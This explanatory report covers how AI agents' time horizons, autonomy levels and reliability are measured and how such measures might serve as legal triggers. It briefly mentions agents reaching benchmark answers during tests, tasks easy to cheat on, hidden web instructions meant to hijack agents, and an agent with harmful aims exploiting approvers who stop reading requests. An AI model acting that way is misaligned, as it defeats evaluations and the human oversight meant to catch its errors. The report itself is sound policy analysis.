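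### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. An agent can also run for a very long time on easy work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) mentions that runs of the Vending-Bench benchmark exceed 20 million tokens although the decisions are simple. It also points out that repeated mistakes can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty, so a long run may be a sign of failure. Many short tasks also do not add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

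The two-hour horizon also applies only to work like the tasks tested, not to everything that takes a person two hours. The tasks come from a few technical fields, and the people METR timed were new to each problem. When METR tested agents on fixes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Two hours of a contractor's time might therefore correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

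Even within METR's tasks, the 50% success rate is an average over very different cases. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knows only the horizon cannot tell which of these groups a new task belongs to.

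### The first trend and the January 2026 revision

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months for six years (207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240). GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in 2025.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. It also removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the doubling times before and after:

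| Models released | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changed, but METR had reused its old estimates for the earliest models, so this row is the weakest test of the new tasks' effect. For the period since 2023, the doubling time is a fifth shorter on the new suite. The models were largely the same, and the main change was the set of tasks. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and considers the new suite an improvement.

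The human times are another source of error. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that most people fail and the rest finish in three hours counts as a three-hour task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because if all the human times are too short by the same proportion, every model's horizon shifts equally and the slope stays the same. METR's chart is therefore fairly reliable for forecasts that need only the slope, but not for determining whether a particular model has passed eight hours.

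### Why 16 hours became the ceiling

METR can locate the task length at which an agent fails half the time only if the agent fails enough of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR researcher Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

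Saturation is easy to see in ordinary benchmark scores, but a saturated time-horizon suite still produces a number, which can be impressively large. The problem shows only in the confidence interval, which a newspaper chart may leave out. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it noted on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. The suite had tasks of up to about 30 hours, but not many, and people had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more.

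A month later METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It concluded from past trends and a little information from Anthropic that the model was roughly as capable as expected for that date. This conclusion may well be right, but it is closer to an informed opinion than to a measurement.

### Messy tasks, human graders and other fields

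Longer tasks would let METR measure more capable models, but they would not answer the complaint that its tasks are too tidy. Each one comes with complete instructions and a program that checks the result. Kwa and colleagues scored their own tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works, and found that models did worse on the messier of two tasks of equal length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of tasks lasting a minute or longer, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. Models have improved greatly since then, so the 30% figure is out of date. METR's better defence is that success rose at a similar pace on the messy and tidy halves. The objection therefore applies more to the number of hours METR reports than to the trend.

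METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when a person judges their work as a whole than when an automatic check grades it. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 test of code changes that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. All the changes had passed the benchmark's checks, but the people who maintain such software would have rejected roughly half of them.

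METR has also found similar exponential growth in fields outside its suite, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If so, an agent with a ten-hour horizon in programming might have a horizon of a few minutes in another job, so any quoted horizon should include the field it applies to.

### The November 2026 update

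By autumn METR had largely stopped relying on the old suite for new models. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks in September. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another had the model judge conceptual arguments. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on the speedrun, a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic's researchers. It found a substantial step forward "on verifiable tasks".

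On 20 November METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and open-ended tasks whose results no program can check. On the longer tasks, the exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In January Cotra had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

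Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff graded the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the models were improving: METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

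A likely reason for the difference is that in reinforcement learning a developer can automatically reward code that runs, but cannot easily score a choice of research topic that may take a year to prove good or bad. The update contains few tasks that require judgment, so it is limited evidence of how wide the gap is. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the figure of a working week is also rough.

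OpenAI reported in the same week that its models performed worse on tasks its employees had given them than on METR's original suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such data from OpenAI and Google to calculate 80% horizons for real work. According to Faisal, Naam's results were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from METR's chart for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long.

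The gap is probably real, but the ratios are unreliable. METR had not measured those models' horizons, so Naam compared the company data with horizons inferred from Epoch's index. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If 15% of employees' requests were impossible or too vague for anyone to carry out, the agent in the earlier example would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would drop from 30 minutes to less than 8, even though its ability had not changed.

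### A fixed horizon as a legal trigger

If a legislature required extra safeguards for any model with a 50% horizon above three hours, GPT-5 would have been exempt on METR's old suite, where its horizon was 2 hours 18 minutes, and covered on the new one, where it was 3 hours 34 minutes. The law could specify which suite to use, but a suite fixed by statute could not grow as models improved, and its tasks would eventually end up in training data.

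A small number of tasks can also decide the result. *How to game the METR plot* observes that the original suite had only six samples between two and four hours long, most of them from hacking contests, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests. If a law applied only to models above a certain horizon, a developer could instead lower the measured horizon by leaving hacking out of the training. That would be welcome under a rule about cyberattacks, but the model might be just as capable as before of running a laboratory.

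The drafter would also have to choose a success rate. The example agent has a horizon of 30 minutes at 80% and nearly 18 hours at 10%. A company that lets an agent run its payroll needs far better than 80%, but 10% may be enough for a criminal who can try the same attack on hundreds of targets.

Timing people is slow and expensive. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, because METR pays at least $50 an hour. Few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for the month it would take. Only about half of the human attempts on the longer tasks in the original study succeeded. If that rate held and failed attempts took just as long, each usable measurement would cost about $16,000. A government could easily afford this for a few dozen tasks. Finding the people would be harder, and by the time they had finished, testing the leading models might require even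 longer tasks.

At the pace reported in November, horizons grow tenfold in a year. If a legislature set a limit of 40 hours when the best models had horizons of four hours, it would have about twelve months to build and time a set of tasks well beyond 40 hours. If it had only the old tasks, the measurement would fail around when the first model reached the limit. The developer could then correctly argue that an interval from 5 to 66 hours does not prove that its model had passed 40.

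A rule could avoid this by letting the upper end of the interval trigger the duty. Uncertainty would then count against the developer, who would have a reason to pay for longer tasks. The rule could serve as a first filter, as compute thresholds do, but it would be a poor basis for forbidding a release.

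## Levels of autonomy

An agent with a long time horizon may still have little autonomy. A bank might make a very capable agent wait for approval before each command, while an office lets a weak program reorder printer paper every week without asking anybody. The office's program has more autonomy, although the bank's agent could do far harder work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a choice that developers can change while keeping the same model and tools.

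Autonomy matters for safety because a mistake by an unsupervised agent can take effect before anybody sees it. Lawmakers might therefore want duties to increase with autonomy, and they would need a scale of autonomy to do that.

### What the driving levels measure

Engineers have long graded automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. The best-known scale today is J3016, a standard for driving automation that the engineering body SAE International first issued in 2014. The table is based on SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of that first edition.

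| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when something goes wrong | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Some |
| 2: Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Some |
| 3: Conditional | System | System | Driver, when asked | Some |
| 4: High | System | System | System | Some |
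| 5: Full | System | System | System | All that a human driver could manage |

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it can work, such as dry motorways in daylight. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* explains that a level 3 system still needs a person because a system that can drive normally may not be able to cope with a failure.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) assigns these roles according to how the system is designed, regardless of what people do. Somebody who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels during a single journey.

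The scale works fairly well for cars because driving is one task with familiar conditions. It doesn't cover choosing the destination, but an agent told to "cut our computing costs" must decide what to aim for as well as how to get there. A carmaker can list road types and weather, but nobody can list everything an agent might meet on the open web, including pages with hidden instructions meant to hijack it. A car in trouble can usually pull over, while an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave it broken.

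J3016 has critics even in its own field. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch between what the standard covers and what carmakers, officials and drivers need from it, but also concluded that proposing a clearly better scheme is difficult.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define their levels by the user's role. Their example is an agent that researches a report, but the levels also apply to coding agents. Suppose an online shop wants a coding agent to fix a fault in its payment page. The model, tools and request are the same at every level, and only the agent's permissions change.

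| Level | User's role | What the coding agent may do | What the programmer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Read files and suggest changes when asked | Plans the work and decides on every change |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edit files and run tests for its share of an agreed plan | Does the rest, and can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plan and make all the edits, stopping at set points for advice | Comments and states preferences, but does not edit |
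| 4 | Approver | Do everything except publish the fix or use a password without permission | Says yes or no |
| 5 | Observer | Publish the fix to the live site as well | Reads the logs and can shut the agent down |

Neighbouring levels can be hard to tell apart. A level 3 agent asks what kind of report the user wants, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. A developer could turn one into the other by rewording the agent's question.

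A higher level is not always more dangerous. A level 5 agent sealed inside a simulation can do little harm, whereas the shop's level 4 agent needs only one click to change how customers pay. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about developers' safety tests. If one agent can earn money unaided and another needs only a simple approval to do the same, the two pose similar risks, even though only the first would succeed in a test of unaided work.

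Driving levels and user roles also differ in whether they require ability. A level 5 car must be able to drive on any road a person could, but an agent can be level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale however poorly it performs, because the level means only that nobody can intervene except to switch it off.

### Autonomy beside other dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents on four dimensions, each from 0 to 5:

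- **Autonomy** is the capacity to act without outside direction or control.
- **Efficacy** is how much an agent can change its surroundings, weighted by how much those surroundings matter.
- **Goal complexity** runs from a single direct aim to many subgoals that the agent must balance and put in order.
- **Generality** is the range of tasks the agent can handle.

AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get an autonomy rating of 3, so a rule based on autonomy alone would put them in the same class. But AlphaGo can affect only a board game, so its efficacy rating is 1, while the Claude agent's is 3. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 for both autonomy and efficacy but only 2 for generality.

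The efficacy rating combines the size of an agent's effects with one of three environments: simulated, physical, or "mediated", where the agent affects the world only through people. Many software agents fit none of these. For example, an agent that sends a bank transfer moves real money without a robot arm or a human intermediary. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that tools let the Claude agent act more directly, but still treat its environment as mainly mediated.

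The autonomy levels are adapted from J3016, and their wording still mixes permission with ability. At level 4, for example, a system "can independently perform all tasks" in certain circumstances. It is unclear which level applies to the bank's agent, since it could do the work alone but isn't permitted to.

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues rank autonomy by the AI's role, from a tool at level 1 through consultant, collaborator and expert to a fully autonomous agent. They argue that greater capability makes the higher levels possible but not compulsory. Feng and colleagues add that strong models are also useful at the low levels.

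The same label can mean different things on different scales. In *Levels of AGI*, the consultant is the AI, at level 2, while on Feng and colleagues' scale it is the human user, at level 3. The numbers don't match between scales either. The AI Agent Index, a survey of commercial products, equates level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale with level 2 on Feng and colleagues'. A statute that referred to "level 3 autonomy" would therefore have to name the scale.

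### Measuring autonomy in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used two kinds of records from late 2025 and early 2026. For Claude Code, the company could follow whole sessions, and it timed each turn from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and at least 45 minutes by early January 2026, though that minimum later fell somewhat.

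The increase in turn length was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that users' growing trust and ambition contributed to it. The company acknowledges that turn length is a rough measure, because a faster model finishes sooner and so appears less autonomous.

Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions had all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking each step and start monitoring the work as a whole.

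That is plausible, but the people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and they may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. People also interrupt for reasons other than checking safety. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The other records were 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command) made by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Routine checks on whether a system was running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Most calls were low-risk. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of all calls, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

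The 73% figure is probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also could not always tell real actions from tests, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later. The most worrying finding may be that only 67% of actions on the hardest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 87% on the simplest, since mistakes are probably harder to spot on hard tasks.

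### Reading the code instead

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried to rate agents' autonomy without running them, which costs less and avoids the risk of an agent doing harm during the test. Three researchers inspected the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework for agents, and rated five attributes of each application as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Some settings are easy to find. For instance, one line of AutoGen code determines whether an agent consults a person always, only about when to stop, or never.

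The table shows how many applications received each rating and how well the raters agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions it can take | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment it runs in | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| How freely its agents interact | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
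| How well people can observe it | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

Overall agreement among the raters was 0.64, which is respectable for a pilot. But they agreed least about what an agent can do, the attribute a safety regulator would probably care about most. Developers can add their own tools, which are harder to assess than a standard setting.

The separate ratings are more informative than a single level. GPT-Academic always consults its user but can run any code on an unprotected machine. AutoTx never consults anyone, but it has only preset tools and runs inside a protective container. It is hard to say which application is more autonomous, and a regulator would want to know about both differences.

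Code inspection showed that most developers kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, so a rule about defaults could affect many products at once. However, Cihon and colleagues found one application, Composio, that consistently overrode the default protection for running code. Code inspection cannot show whether the person reads what the agent asks.

### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) placed 30 widely used agents on the five-role scale, using public documents and developers' replies. Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 or 5. On business platforms, customers designed an agent at levels 1 or 2 and then often let it run at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an event such as a new email.

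A single product could cover much of the autonomy scale. ChatGPT, for example, ranged from answering a question to acting on websites by itself, and users may not foresee which requests lead to real actions.

The researchers looked for eight kinds of public safety information on each of the 30 agents and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 agents had what it calls frontier levels of autonomy, and developers had disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of them. An evaluation of the underlying model is a poor substitute, because much of an agent's behaviour depends on its tools and permissions. Four of the agents could act alone but had no documented way for a user to stop them.

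These figures measure how much developers disclose, not how safe their agents are. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and a company may have run tests or built a stop button without saying so publicly. Only four developers sent substantive comments on their entries. The survey also stops at the end of 2025, so it omits newer products.

### Autonomy as a legal trigger

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act requires only "varying levels of autonomy", so regulators can't use it to rank agents. A legislature that imposed a duty at, say, level 4 would have to decide who bears that duty when the level changes. The shop's programmer can move the coding agent from level 4 to level 5 by ticking a box, months after the developer released it. The developer may never find out, and the programmer may not know that the change could have legal consequences.

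An agent's level is also a poor guide to how carefully anyone supervises it. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and agree to everything, and that an agent with harmful aims could exploit this to get risky actions approved. If a law followed J3016 and assigned roles by design, the shop's agent would stay at level 4 even if the programmer approved every request without reading it.

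Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, saying this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would prefer rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The company sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but its usage data suggest that many people turn approvals off once they know the product. Its evidence comes mainly from programming, where people can test the result before releasing it. The case for requiring approval in advance is stronger for payments and prescriptions, which may be impossible to reverse.

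To deal with changing settings, Feng and colleagues propose certifying an agent for a stated deployment. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The outside body would run its own tests and issue a certificate. Any change to the model, tools or environment would require renewal, with a quicker procedure for minor updates. This would work better for a hospital that runs the same agent for a year than for a software firm that adds tools every week.

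The proposed test for assigning a level needs improvement. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen score, a person helps a little more in each round until it succeeds, and the level depends on the least help it needs. But the paper-ordering program might fail the first round and receive a low level, even though nobody supervises it in the office. To find out how an agent will operate, the certifier also has to look at its permissions.

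The certifier would also have to test the approver. It could cut off the agent's access to live systems, mix some plainly harmful requests in with the real ones, and count how many of the harmful ones the approver refuses. If the approver approved most of them, the certifier could treat the deployment as level 5, whatever its settings.

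## Measuring reliability

An agent that publishes its own fixes to a live website has to get them right nearly every time, and an average benchmark score doesn't show whether it will. Researchers at Princeton University told NIST, the US standards agency, that benchmarks measure almost nothing but accuracy, the share of tasks a system gets right.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 50% of their runs. The first always solves the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest, while the second has an even chance on every task. If each agent runs eight times on a randomly chosen task, the first has a 50% chance of succeeding all eight times and the second has a 0.4% chance (0.5⁸). A company could find out which tasks the first agent can do and give it only those, but it would have to check everything the second one produced.

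### At least one success, or all of them

Two measures distinguish these agents. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. With k = 8, the first agent scores 50% on both, while the second scores 99.6% on pass@8 and 0.4% on pass^8.

A tester who has run a task n times and counted c successes can estimate both:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

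pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. The tester then averages this share over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, four of the ten possible groups of three runs contain no failure, so pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the 80% success rate would give 51%. Cubing overestimates pass^3 on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the cube by more than an unlucky set lowers it.

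*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task on all of k runs, to measure the reliability of customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer who wants, say, to return a water bottle. The agent has to follow the shop's rules, and a program compares the final state of the shop's database with the correct one. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if it had had a 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it had either always completed or always failed each task. Apparently, the model could complete some tasks consistently but others only some of the time.

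GPT-4o is old, but tests from 2026 show the same kind of variation. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one model, GLM-5.1, five times through the same set of programming scenarios. Its overall score, out of 100, had a standard deviation below 1, but the model had mixed results on 16 of the 32 test points. It passed 15 of the others every time and failed one every time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks with several models and found that results varied on 18% to 46% of the tasks, depending on the model. Gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others, so the average barely moved. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the combinations of task and agent setup produced a finished result in some runs but not in others.

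A safety rule may need either measure. A bank that lets an agent make payments should care about pass^k. For a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a network, pass@k is more useful, because a criminal can ignore the failed attempts and use the one that works.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries.

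| Dimension | Metrics | How the researchers measure them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; use of resources such as time and money | Run each task five times and compare the runs |
| Robustness | Tool faults; changes to data formats and tool interfaces; reworded instructions | Divide accuracy under the changed conditions by ordinary accuracy, with a cap of 1 |
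| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | Ask the agent after each task for a confidence score from 0 to 100, then compare it with the result |
| Safety | Compliance with rules; severity of harm when the agent breaks one | Have another language model read the record of the run |

The score for outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the score is meant to measure consistency separately from ability.

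The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Where possible, the team set the models' "temperature", which controls deliberate randomness, to zero. The results still varied from run to run, for reasons such as rounding in the chips' arithmetic and the load on the server.

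### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Accuracy rose greatly over those two years, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. On τ-bench, Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives that early model an accuracy of 20.5% and a consistency of 0.74, while the university's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives 79.5% and 0.84. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 had a consistency of only 0.61.

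The other dimensions changed unevenly. Agents recovered well from broken tools, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to attempt a task. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

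Part of the lag in reliability comes from how the researchers score consistency. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate of the 15 agents was right 12.9% of the time but tied for the highest outcome consistency, at 0.84. Most of that score must come from failing the same questions every time. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time falls from 1 to 0 on this metric, although it has become more useful. Rabanser and colleagues correctly reply to a related objection that two agents with the same accuracy can have very different patterns of failure. The metric is therefore good for comparing agents of similar accuracy, but less suitable for tracking a trend from weak models to strong ones.

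The measurements have also needed correction. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the formula in an early version of the paper scored a task 0 unless every attempt had the same result, so four successes out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. Agents could also access GAIA's answers during the test, in a file available to them and on websites that hosted copies. The researchers fixed the formula and blocked these routes, and their main conclusion still held. But a regulator that had written a minimum consistency score into a rule would have had to change the rule.

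The study used only one kind of software around the models on each benchmark, and newer models have since overtaken all 15. It is therefore better evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge than of how reliable the leading agents are in December 2026.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, it should succeed on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. To measure calibration error, a tester groups tasks by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of tasks in each group. The calibration score is 1 minus this error.

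Suppose three agents each get 69 of 100 invoices right. Agent A gives 90% confidence to 60 invoices and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It gives 60% confidence to the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%. Its calibration error is

0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09

so its calibration score is 0.91. The table compares it with two others.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Calibration | Brier score |
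|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on 60 invoices, 60% on 40 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| B | 69% on every invoice | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| C | 95% on the 69 it gets right, 30% on the 31 it gets wrong | 0.87 | 0.97 |

Agent B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an accountant decide which invoices to check. Agent C has the worst calibration but is by far the most useful, because the accountant can find every mistake by checking the 31 low-confidence invoices. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. The Brier score, as Rabanser and colleagues use it, is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, and it increases with better calibration and better discrimination.

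Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models had become worse. Discrimination matters for any rule that lets an agent handle the cases it is sure about and send the rest to a person. With good calibration alone, a company could estimate roughly how many mistakes to expect, but not which cases were likely to contain them.

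### The cost of proving that failures are rare

METR's 80% time horizon allows one failure in five, but an agent that moves money needs a far better record. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of n independent trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. The tester needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

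0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent's failure rate is less than 1 in 1,000. If the agent fails once, the tester needs about 4,750 trials in all to support the same claim. Supporting a claim of a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
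|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

Running three thousand trials is practical if a program can check the results, but if a person needs ten minutes to judge each one, the judging takes 500 hours. Running 26 tasks five times each gives only 130 trials, and a perfect record would rule out only failure rates above about 2.3%.

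### Safety integrity levels

Industrial engineers have worked with strict reliability targets for decades. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions, such as an automatic shutdown when the pressure in a chemical reactor gets too high, into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A function whose failure would do more harm needs a higher level, which means a lower permitted probability of dangerous failure and more rigorous development. Rabanser and colleagues put the limit for SIL 4, the highest level, at 1 in 100,000. For equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, engineers usually describe SIL 4 as a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per demand. Demonstrating even the 1 in 10,000 rate by testing alone would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

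Besides testing equipment, engineers consider how many faults it can detect by itself and how carefully its makers developed it. With ordinary software, they can also read the code and sometimes prove that it works. Levy and Perl report that exact proofs become impractical for neural networks with more than a few thousand neurons, so a certifier of AI has to depend more on testing than a certifier of a reactor's shutdown system does.

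A second safeguard can reduce the amount of testing needed. If an agent gets one payment in 100 wrong and a separate check catches 99 of every 100 wrong payments, only one payment in 10,000 goes through wrong. A tester could test the agent with a few hundred ordinary payments and the check with a few hundred deliberately wrong ones. But this estimate holds only if the check does not tend to miss the particular mistakes the agent makes. Rabanser and colleagues warn that language-model agents often share training data and fail in similar ways, so a fixed rule or a person may make a better check than a second model.

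### A statistical certificate for AI

Levy and Perl propose certifying AI in two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs on which the system must meet it, such as camera images with up to a certain amount of glare. Then a tester samples the system's behaviour, without access to its internals, and calculates an upper limit on its failure rate. The system passes if that limit is no higher than the rate the authority set.

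The sampling method, RoMA, suits models that assign a confidence to each possible answer. The tester starts with an image the model classifies correctly, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the highest confidence the model gives to any wrong answer on each copy. If these confidences follow a bell curve, the tester can use its centre and width to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set limit, even if none did in the sample. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for many images and averages the results.

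The bell curve lets the tester estimate rare failures from a modest sample, but it is also the method's weak point. An event with a probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the centre, while a sample of a few thousand will seldom contain anything beyond four. The numbers could fit the curve well in the middle and badly at the edge, where the failures are. Levy and Perl report a check of the method on text with typing errors, in which the estimate was 94.44% and the true figure was 94.61%. That is accurate enough to support a claim about one failure in 20, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

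Their main example is an automatic braking system with a target of one failure per billion hours, the figure used in aviation. They divide this allowance among causes such as glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. The example has no measured results. They suggest calculating the sample size in advance with Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. For a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence, the test would need more than 2 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 70,000 years at a million images a second.

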